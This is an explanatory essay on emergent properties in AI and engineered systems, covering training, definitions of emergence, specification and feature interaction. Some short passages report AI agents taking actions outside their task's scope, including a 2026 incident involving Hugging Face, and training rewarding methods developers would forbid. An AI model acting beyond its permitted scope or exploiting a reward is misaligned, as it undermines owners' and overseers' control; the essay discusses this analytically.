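# Whether complex AI systems can be built without emergent properties, and what it would cost

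## How programmed and trained AI systems differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do work ordinarily requiring human intelligence, such as translating a letter or writing software. A programmer can build such a machine by writing the rules it follows, or by writing a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a large set of numbers until the machine's output fits a collection of examples. Engineers call this procedure training and its product a trained model. ChatGPT, Claude and the other well-known AI systems of the 2020s are trained models with some hand-written software around them.

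Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, so there is no list of what it will do. Large models can turn out to have abilities their makers did not plan and habits they did not want. Researchers often call these emergent, a word with several meanings. Building a complex AI system without them would mean settling its behaviour in advance with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Whether people could do this is partly a question about engineering and partly one about money and law.

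### A spam filter built both ways

A spam filter, which sends each email to either the inbox or the junk folder, is simple enough to illustrate the difference between programmed and trained systems. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described building one of each kind.

He began by reading spam, looking for typical features, such as the opening "Dear Friend", and writing rules to catch them. A single test for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate emails marked as spam). He spent about six months on this approach, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to recognise. As he made the rules stricter, they caught more legitimate mail, which most users mind far more than receiving some spam.

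Then he stopped writing rules about spam and wrote a program that counts words. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. For every word, the program compares the counts in the two piles and works out the probability that a message containing the word is spam. With piles of equal size, a word that turned up 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail would get 40 / (40 + 2 × 5) = 0.8. The 5 counts double because Graham preferred to err on the side of letting mail through. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

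P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

If P is above 0.9, the message goes to the junk folder. In Graham's table "madam" had a probability of 0.99 and "shortest" one of 0.047, so a message with only those two words would score about 0.83 and reach the inbox.

This filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. Graham counted these results from his own mailbox and gave no comparable totals for his six months of work on rules, so the figures illustrate the contrast better than they measure it. The table's contents are more informative. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word, and "describe" never occurred in his 4,000 spam messages. Graham had not thought of either rule before the filter derived them from his mail.

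The two filters also fail differently. One piece of spam got through the counting filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris", which appeared in Graham's legitimate mail because he wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris. If a hand-written rule had let that message in, he could have found the rule and changed it. In the counting filter, no line of the program was wrong, so the remedies were to feed in more mail or to count something else, such as pairs of words.

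Graham still designed much of the counting filter himself. By trial and error, he chose to double the word counts from legitimate email and to assign a probability of 0.4 to words that were new to the program. In this sense, a trained system is a hand-written program that contains a learned table, and the practical question is how much of its behaviour comes from the table.

### From counting to training

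Graham's program gets its numbers by counting, while large AI models get theirs by repeated correction. A programmer can rebuild the spam filter to use correction with little change. The rebuilt filter gives every word a weight. To judge a message, it adds up the weights of the message's words to get a total s, then turns s into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.5 when s is zero and approaches 1 as s grows. Graham's formula gives the same result if each word's weight is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the spam probability his program assigns to that word. "Madam" then weighs 4.6 and "shortest" weighs −3.0, and their total of 1.6 converts to a probability of about 0.83.

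Programmed and trained systems differ in where their weights come from. Suppose a program's weights all start at zero and it is shown a spam message that consists of "madam" and "shortest". It gives a probability of 0.5 that the message is spam. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which here is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a modest step, both weights rise from 0 to 0.25, the program's answer for the same message rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The weight for "shortest" should not have risen, but legitimate messages that contain the word will push it back down. As this repeats over thousands of messages, the weights settle.

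Each weight is a parameter, a number set by training rather than by a person. Training searches for parameters that make the training loss, which is the average loss over the examples, small. The programmer chose the examples, the form of the sum and the measure of error. What the program treats as suspicious follows from those choices, though the programmer may never have considered it.

Modern AI models are neural networks, in which thousands of such sums, arranged in layers, feed into further sums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a model that processes images. Its first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Training produces these responses because they help to reduce the error, and no engineer codes them.

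A layered network is harder to interpret than the spam filter. In Graham's table every parameter belongs to one word, so anyone who wonders why a message went to the junk folder can look up its words. A weight deep inside a network means little except in combination with many others. The obscurity of large models comes from learning at great size and through many layers, not from learning itself, since a learned table can be readable. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes AI as "grown more than designed". He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot describe its overall behavior in a way that people can fully understand. He also calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, and says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

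### How developers make a large model

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an immense body of text. The loss is the same one used for the spam filter, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

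The text-prediction loss has no terms specific to translation, arithmetic or programming. A model improves at these tasks to the extent that they help it predict text, which is the main reason a developer cannot determine a model's abilities from the instructions that produced it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which further training then shapes. Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model meant to help radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output without an example answer to copy, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Either way, the developer defines success but not how to achieve it, so any method that earns a high score becomes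 more likely, including methods the developer would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) measure scale by the amount of training computation and the number of parameters. The amount of training data usually grows with both. A larger model's performance can often be predicted from smaller models, but they report that on some tasks it jumps in a way the general trend does not predict. By the end of 2025, more of the improvement in performance was coming from training after the pretraining stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

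A capability is a kind of task that a model can perform, whether or not anyone trained it for that task. It differs from a behaviour, which is what the model does in a given situation. For example, a model may be capable of writing malicious software but refuse every request to do so. Developers learn about capabilities mostly by testing, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

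An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A spam filter only sorts email, but an agent told to keep an inbox clear might write replies, cancel subscriptions or delete an account, none of which its owner specified. Unplanned behaviour matters more in agents because it has effects outside the conversation. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's own agents took actions outside the scope of their task in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

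### Three questions and four answers

The spam filter suggests one difficulty in building a complex AI system whose designers specify everything it does. No one has a complete definition of spam. People recognise it when they see it, but they disagree about particular messages. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order doesn't have this problem, because alphabetical order can be fully defined.

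If a complex AI system can be built without emergent properties, its builders would have to write and check the specification, and accept any loss in what the system can do. Graham spent half a year on rules that he then replaced with about a page of counting code.

The last question is whether a legislature or court could require developers to build from specifications, or to practise throttling, which means deliberately keeping a model's capabilities, or access to them, below what the developer could provide. This question depends on the others because a requirement makes little sense if developers cannot meet it, and how reasonable it is depends on what it would cost.

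The question is pressing in late 2026 because leading AI companies have themselves begun to ask for limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a limit, to be revised over time, on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. It also calls for proof of sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. On the same day, Dario Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation to slow the technology down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that his company Anthropic, which makes Claude, has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January.

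Four groups tend to answer this question differently. Complexity scientists, who study systems of many interacting parts, mostly think emergence is unavoidable. Berti and colleagues trace this view to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check programs against specifications, think specified systems are achievable for those willing to do the work. Builders of large models think their products' value comes from abilities nobody programmed. Pachocki, for example, credits most progress to scale and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling. Advocates of limits would accept weaker systems if they were predictable, and some want the law to require this. One of them is the Texas congressman Greg Casar, who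 called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

These groups are partly addressing different questions. The complexity scientists and the formal-methods researchers disagree about what is possible, often with different kinds of system in mind. The builders' argument is about cost, and it would hold even if a fully specified system were feasible. People also don't always fit neatly into one group. Pachocki has spent years scaling models up, but he writes that no laboratory has solved the problems of control well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

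## What counts as an emergent property

Complexity scientists, formal-methods researchers and the builders of large models disagree about emergence partly because they mean different things by it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the term has no single accepted definition. At least six are in use. A useful system could easily lack emergence in some of these senses but must have it in others.

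Four examples help distinguish the senses of "emergent". An aircraft can fly. A phantom traffic jam forms without an accident or roadworks when one driver on a crowded road brakes a little, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back eventually stop. A pocket calculator adds numbers using circuits that engineers designed to do so. A large language model may also add three-digit numbers, although pretraining only rewarded it for predicting text.

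### Properties that the parts lack

In the broadest sense, an emergent property is one that a whole system has and its parts lack. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, gives the example of controlled flight, which requires wings, propulsion, a control system and the right connections between them. All four cases fit this definition, since a single car is not a traffic jam and no single transistor or language model parameter can add 347 and 268.

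Nearly everything else qualifies too. The philosopher David Chalmers complains in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that by this definition even file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues narrow the definition to properties of a new kind, which people can explain only with concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation. An aircraft weighs more than any of its parts, but its weight is only "resultant" because the parts have weight too. Flight and addition both pass this stricter test. Engineers could avoid emergence in this sense only by building machines that did nothing new when assembled, which would defeat the purpose of assembling them.

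### Behaviour that only a simulation can reveal

The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more demanding definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). It applies to systems whose parts change over time according to some rule, which he calls the microdynamic. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly to see what happens. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside.

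Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

Suppose the only living cells are three in a horizontal row. The middle one has two living neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one touch all three living cells, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and at the next step the column becomes a row again. The grid will show a row after any even number of steps, so we can predict its state after a million steps without working through them.

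Other patterns allow no such shortcut, as far as anyone knows. The R pentomino is a cluster of five cells that spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. People ran it to find out whether it would grow forever, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps.

Weak emergence does not come only from training, since it also occurs in Conway's Game of Life, a hand-written program whose rules fit in two sentences. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) contrasts neural networks with conventional algorithms, which he considers fully predictable because a person can trace them rule by rule. But tracing the rules is itself a simulation, so being able to trace the R pentomino, a starting pattern in Life, doesn't help anyone predict where it will end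 up without simulating it.

Havlík's argument is stronger for neural networks. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can derive a large model's abilities from that arithmetic without running the model. He also cites an experiment in which changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot easily predict which model a training run will produce. It is weaker evidence about a finished model, because the parameters no longer change and there might still be a shorter way to derive the model's behaviour than running it.

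The pocket calculator's addition is not weakly emergent, because anyone who knows arithmetic can predict, without tracing the transistors, that it will display 615 for 347 + 268. Phantom traffic jams are a mixed case. We can predict from theory that they will form on a busy road, but we have to simulate the cars to find out where and when a particular one will form.

Whether the aircraft's flight is weakly emergent depends on what counts as a part. Bedau accepts that even a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to the knife's molecules. Flight may also be weakly emergent relative to air molecules, but a designer can use a short formula to calculate lift from the wing's area and the aircraft's speed. The Engineering Professors Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* likewise warns that emergence depends on where engineers draw a system's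 boundaries. A claim to have built a system without weak emergence therefore means little unless the builder specifies the parts.

### Properties that no calculation could reveal

Strong emergence is much rarer, if it exists at all. According to Chalmers, a phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional fundamental laws that connect brain states to experiences.

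Bedau objects to a related version in which the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that any working science relies on it. Builders of AI systems do not have to settle the matter, because none of the four cases is strongly emergent. A traffic jam consists of cars braking, and a language model's answer follows by arithmetic from its parameters and input.

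Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" differently from Bedau, to mean anything unexpected given the rules of the lower level. A glider in the Game of Life is weakly emergent for Chalmers because few people who read the rules would expect one. Under Bedau's definition, a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because it repeats a four-step cycle and anyone can calculate where it will be later. Chalmers's definition depends on what people expect, so a phenomenon can stop being weakly emergent as they learn more.

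### A shorter description that predicts the whole

Physicists often use "emergent" to mean nearly the opposite of what Bedau means. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Describing each one takes six numbers, three for position and three for momentum, so describing them all takes 1.5 × 10²³. Yet anyone who halves the volume of the air at a constant temperature can use Boyle's law to predict that its pressure will double, without knowing anything about individual molecules.

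Krakauer and colleagues consider such a description the minimum for any claim of emergence. It must replace a mass of detail with a few large-scale quantities and still predict what the system will do. They read Philip Anderson's 1972 maxim "more is different" in this way: the new quantities, and the rules that connect them, are what is different. Nothing has to happen suddenly or surprise anyone. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

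- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simple description.
- Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly or abruptly as some quantity changes, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation lends itself to a new description.
- Compression: the system contains a shortened representation of something and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
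- Novel bases: the system acquires a set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it can represent everything else it needs.
- Generalisation: a system that adapts can use what it acquired on one task to solve different ones.

Weak emergence means that there is no shortcut to a system's behaviour, and a compressed description is a shortcut, but the same system can have both because they can concern different aspects of its behaviour. Bedau notes that most random starting patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, and that one can measure the proportion quite accurately by running many of them. That proportion predicts roughly how many of a thousand new patterns will produce a glider, but not which ones. Similarly, one can use the density and average speed of cars to describe a traffic jam as a wave that moves backwards along the road, but not to predict which driver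 will brake first.

An aircraft has a compressed description as well. The lift on a wing is ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends mainly on its shape and angle. If the speed doubles and the rest stays the same, the lift quadruples, regardless of how the individual air molecules move.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that all engineered systems need emergence in this sense, because they have to work regardless of irrelevant microscopic details. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of a computer chip, whose millions of transistors probably each have a unique arrangement of atoms. The circuit designer can ignore these differences as long as every transistor performs within its specification. If a calculator's answers depended on the exact position of those atoms, two calculators from the same factory might give different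 answers to 347 + 268. A machine without compressed descriptions would be less predictable, so people who want predictable AI have no reason to want this kind of emergence removed.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that engineers seldom call a calculator's functions emergent, because somebody designed them. A quartz crystal's ability to produce a voltage under pressure is different because nobody designed it. To account for systems that learn, the researchers distinguish two types of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, typical of physics and chemistry, many simple parts following simple rules produce a complex whole. In "knowledge-in" emergence, typical of brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from a complex environment, and adaptation changes the parts individually.

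A language model is clearly a knowledge-in system, so correct answers alone do not show that anything has emerged inside it. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs. A model might have memorised the sums of many of these pairs, or it might have learned something like the school method of addition, which needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A score of 80% on an addition test could come from either, but only the school method would be a compressed representation.

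Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out, and even then the evidence can be disputed. One model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this picture as a possible example of emergence through compression, but they note that another study described it as a large "bag of heuristics". They found only weak evidence that the model used the picture to predict moves.

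### Abilities that appear with size, and behaviour nobody planned

Language-model researchers usually use the term differently. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2022 definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which emergent abilities are "not present in smaller-scale models but are present in large-scale models". Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers still dispute how sudden such jumps really are.

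This definition compares models of different sizes, so it does not apply to a single aircraft or calculator. A program that works only when it is complete will always seem to improve suddenly. An unfinished calculator also goes from useless to accurate when someone connects the last wire, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence.

Engineers concerned with safety tend to call a property emergent when it is unexpected. In *What are Emergent Properties and How Do They Affect the Engineering of Complex Systems?*, the computer scientist Christopher Johnson (2006) describes emergent properties as unexpected behaviours that come from interactions between a system's components and their environment. Some are welcome, as when people find uses for a product that its designers never intended, but others undermine safety requirements.

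Chalmers similarly defines emergent properties as interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals for the system. He borrows the example of an operating system that starts to overload at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. The two definitions differ on phantom traffic jams, which planners expect but do not want, so the jams would count as emergent for Chalmers but not for Johnson. Unanticipated behaviour, in the strict sense, is behaviour that designers neither specified nor foresaw.

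By this test, an aircraft's flight and a calculator's addition are not emergent. A language model's addition is harder to classify. Nobody specified it, and it may well have surprised the builders of the first models that could do it, but a developer training a large model today would expect it. The same ability can therefore be unanticipated in one model and expected in a later one. What the makers knew matters a great deal for safety and blame, though a physicist might find a test that depends on it unsatisfactory.

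### Whether emergence disappears once someone explains it

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argues in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that all emergence is relative to our theories of how the whole follows from the parts. If a traffic model leaves out the fact that fast cars cannot overtake slow ones on a crowded road, jams will look emergent. Once the modeller adds a rule that the faster cars have to brake, jams follow from the behaviour of the cars, and more sophisticated models predict phantom jams too. On Rushby's account, properties are emergent until people learn to explain them, after which they are resultant. He suspects that weak emergence is just a name for behaviour that current theories leave unexplained.

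If he is right, enough research could in principle rid any system of emergence. Hermann Kopetz, who helped Rushby with that work, takes a different view. He and his colleagues want a definition that depends on the system and not on the observer, and their example is deadlock. In a seat-reservation program, one type of process might lock the payment record and then the seat, while another locks them in the reverse order. Either type can run by itself without trouble. But if one process holds the payment record while the other holds the seat, each waits forever for the other to finish. Deadlock baffled programmers until they worked out a full explanation in about 1970. Kopetz and his colleagues still call it emergent, because a process running alone never halts in this way.

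The two sides disagree mostly about what the word "emergent" means. Both accept that deadlock has an explanation, and a programmer who understands that explanation can prevent this deadlock by making every process lock the payment record first.

A more serious objection to Rushby is that some behaviour has no description shorter than the system itself. Kopetz and colleagues take the general point from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that a complex structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. The R pentomino seems to be an example. A known rule explains what happens to every cell at every step, but people still had to run it to learn that it stops growing. Bedau therefore insists that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on whether anyone has found them. Rushby himself writes that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than themselves,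 which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that weak emergence only reflects ignorance.

Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and he admits that such proofs are generally missing, so his case rests on what people have observed when they run these systems. An engineer usually cannot tell whether a shorter description of a particular system is impossible or just undiscovered, and this is true of large language models. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". That finding is tentative, so Rushby may still be right about these models.

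His account seems too broad for Bedau's kind of emergence, but it fits unanticipated behaviour well. Better theories do remove surprises, as they did with deadlock.

### The senses that leave the question open

| Sense of "emergent" | Aircraft flying | Phantom traffic jam | Calculator adding | Language model adding | Could a useful system lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A property the parts lack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
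| Weak emergence (derivable only by simulation) | Perhaps, relative to air molecules; no, relative to wing area and speed | Yes for the time and place of a particular jam | No | Apparently, but without proof | Yes for simple systems; open for complex ones |
| Strong emergence (not derivable even in principle) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A compressed description that predicts the whole | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Unknown without looking inside | No |
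| An ability that only larger models have | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes, on the reported scores | Yes |
| Behaviour nobody specified or foresaw | No | Not any more | No | Perhaps in the first such models | Open for complex systems |

In two of these senses, a complex AI system without emergence is impossible, because every useful machine has properties that its parts lack and can be described without most of its details. A system can be built without strong emergence, since ordinary machines don't have it. Developers can avoid abilities that appear only in larger models by not building larger models, or by not using trained models at all, though they may give up a lot by doing so. It is an open question whether complex AI systems can be built without weak emergence or without unanticipated behaviour.

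Surprise and the lack of a shortcut do not always go together. Two deadlocked processes are simple enough to analyse on paper, yet deadlock surprised programmers. The R pentomino's fate, by contrast, no longer surprises anyone who has run it. Running a system can make up for the lack of a shortcut if there are few enough cases to try. A developer could test a language model on all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, provided that the wording of the question stayed fixed and the model always gave the same answer to the same input. Ordinary text has too many cases to test this way, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of only 20 tokens.

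Not every surprise matters. Schoolchildren discovered that 0.7734 on a calculator reads as "hello" upside down, but no one thinks this makes the calculator less safe. Designers can also guarantee some things about a system without being able to predict its detailed behaviour. If they run the Game of Life on a board of 100 by 100 cells, they may not know which patterns will appear, but they know in advance that the board will never hold more than 10,000 living cells.

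## Complete specification and the faults it misses

The limit of 10,000 living cells on the Game of Life board is a small specification. It is easy to prove, but it determines almost nothing about what happens on the board. An AI system without unanticipated behaviour needs a complete specification, which determines every behaviour of the system that anyone will care about.

### What a specification settles

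A specification separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and each new requirement narrows what is acceptable. Suppose the owner of an email agent requires that it never delete a message from anyone in the address book. An agent that does nothing meets this requirement, as it would meet any list of prohibitions. So the owner adds that the agent must answer every invitation within a day. An agent that accepts every invitation, including two dinners on the same evening, meets both requirements.

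The owner could keep adding requirements until every behaviour that met them was acceptable. The specification would then be complete, even if it left open details the owner might not care about, such as whether a reply begins with "Hi" or "Hello". But completeness depends on what the owner cares about, so nobody can check it just by reading the specification.

Sorting names is about as easy to specify as any task. The output must be in alphabetical order, and it must contain exactly the names that went in. Without the second clause, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Even with both clauses, a program that took a century would pass, so most buyers would want a time limit too.

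*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on telephone services, distinguishes specifications that state properties from those that describe behaviour. A property might be that a blocked caller never gets through. A description of behaviour gives the states a telephone can be in, such as idle or ringing, and the events that move it from one to another. Researchers can also write both and check that the described behaviour has the properties.

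A description of behaviour can have no gaps and still be useless as a specification. The parameters of a finished language model, together with the program that runs them, fix the probability of every possible next token for every input. If a developer adopted them as the specification, anything the model did would conform to it.

### Why nobody can list the cases

The most direct specification of a language model would be a table with every prompt in one column and the acceptable answers in the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows just to cover prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁷⁰ would remain.

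A specification therefore has to be a rule that covers cases its author never looked at. Addition has a rule that works for numbers of any length, but nobody has such a rule for translation. For example, the English "you" may become *tu* or *vous* in French, depending on how well the speakers know each other, which the text may never mention.

Developers can write partial rules for translation, but even these go wrong easily. A rule that every number in the original must reappear in the translation would wrongly reject a French translator who turned "5.30 pm" into "17 h 30". Developers could instead require output that a qualified translator would accept. That is a sensible way to judge translations one at a time, but it relies on the translator's unwritten judgment, which nobody can use to prove anything about translations she hasn't read. A programmer who wrote a translation program by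 hand would have the same problem.

### How a verified system can still fail

Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even when it is simple enough for its engineers to write down their requirements P, Q and R and prove that the design meets all of them.

One possibility is that the engineers would also have wanted a property S but never thought of it. If they had tried to verify S, they would have found the fault. Such properties are easy to miss because describing them often takes words that do not apply to the components. Rushby takes an example from Black and Koopman. The main safety goal for a self-driving car is to avoid collisions, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering. Their specifications would deal with things like pressures and angles.

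The other is an interaction that nobody thought of. In Rushby's notation, A‖B means components A and B running together, and ⊢ means that the engineers have proved a property of them. The failure looks like this:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

Engineers can prove that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q, yet find that P fails when all three run together. This happens when something C does, perhaps a way in which it can fail, disturbs the interaction between A and B. A and B are still working correctly, and C is doing what Q requires. Both proofs remain valid because neither covered the three components together. Rushby gives this as the reason that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

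Engineers could catch the bad interaction by proving P again for the whole system, if they had the resources, but more proof would not help with S until someone thought of S.

### Telephone features that defeat each other

Telephone companies have had both problems for decades. Computer-controlled switches made optional features such as call forwarding possible in the 1960s, and different developers have added more since, usually testing each one by itself. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes interactions between features as a notorious source of bugs, overspending and unhappy users.

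Calder and colleagues give an example that fits Rushby's pattern closely. Alice has call screening, which prevents her telephone from connecting to Carol's. Bob has call forwarding, which sends his calls to Carol when his line is busy. Alice calls Bob while he is on the phone, and she reaches Carol. In Rushby's pattern, A is the basic telephone service, B is screening and C is forwarding. Screening and forwarding each work when added to the basic service alone, but Alice's screening fails when both are present.

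The two promises contradict each other in this situation, so no program could satisfy both. Trying to prove both for the combined system would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which customer to disappoint.

In some cases, the features do not record enough information for any rule to give the right answer. Zave imagines that Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk for the day, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's telephone. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should ring at Bob's telephone. The forwarding settings are identical in both cases, but the right behaviour depends on why each person turned forwarding on.

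Another of Zave's examples has a missing requirement. Bob corresponds with Alice through a service that hides his email address. He goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the service passes her message on, and Bob's mail program replies to her directly, which reveals who he is. Both programs worked as specified, but nobody had required that automatic replies preserve anonymity.

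Engineers cannot solve the problem by forbidding interactions, because many are useful. For example, a subscriber with two features for handling a busy line wants a rule that gives one of them priority. That rule creates an interaction, because it makes the other feature behave differently from its own description.

### Routers that fall into step

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex and interconnected. One of his examples was the synchronisation of routers, the devices that pass data between computer networks. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994), Floyd and Jacobson had worked out how this can happen.

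Routers send each other messages at regular intervals to keep their lists of routes up to date. In 1988, at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, Floyd and Jacobson saw routers that sent a message every 120 seconds become completely synchronised within hours of a restart. Network designers had usually assumed that routers started at different times would keep sending at different times.

In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. In one set of simulations with 20 routers, the timer ran for 121 seconds on average and each message took 0.11 seconds to process, so a router on its own would have a cycle of 121.11 seconds. If two routers send at almost the same moment, each has two messages to process, and both restart their timers at the same time, about 0.22 seconds later. They now form a cluster with a cycle of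 about 121.22 seconds. Because this is slightly longer than a single router's cycle, the cluster drifts relative to the other routers until it meets one, which then joins the cluster.

Random variations in timing work against this by occasionally separating a router from its cluster. Whether the routers synchronise depends partly on how many there are, and the change is abrupt. In general, adding one router turns a completely unsynchronised network into a completely synchronised one. An engineer who tested a network just below the threshold would have had no warning. Making the timers more random solves the problem, but it takes a surprising amount of randomness. At the research centre Xerox PARC, where routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the timers would need at least a second of randomness.

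The mechanism is clearer than the harm it causes. In 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT and lost at least 3% of them. In one run, the losses recurred every 90 seconds. Routers had stopped forwarding data while they processed large routing messages. The fault disappeared after the routers' software was changed, but there was no direct evidence that synchronisation had contributed to it. Rushby also notes that Mogul's examples mostly concern slow or unfair performance, not outright failure.

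Steve Gomez (2009), discussing Mogul's paper for a university course in *11/3 Reviews*, doubted that these cases deserve a special name. He objected that the people who write software generally have a view of the whole system, so if they fail to predict its behaviour, they have simply built a buggy system. That seems fair when one team designs everything, but it is less convincing for the internet, where nobody has such a view. Floyd and Jacobson deny that synchronisation comes from small oversights, because correcting one instance in a protocol without randomness is likely to produce another.

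### How many interactions there are to check

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 components give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while 40 give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing can cope with the combinations of telephone features. Many researchers therefore filter out unlikely combinations before analysing the rest.

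The task may be easier than these numbers make it look. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that most of the software failures NIST studied depended on one or two conditions, and nearly all on six at most. A failure that depends on two conditions might occur only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2.

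If a program has 20 on/off settings, trying every combination takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tests. Testers can try all four combinations for every pair of settings with just eight well-chosen tests, because each test sets all 20 at once and so tries one combination for each of the 190 pairs.

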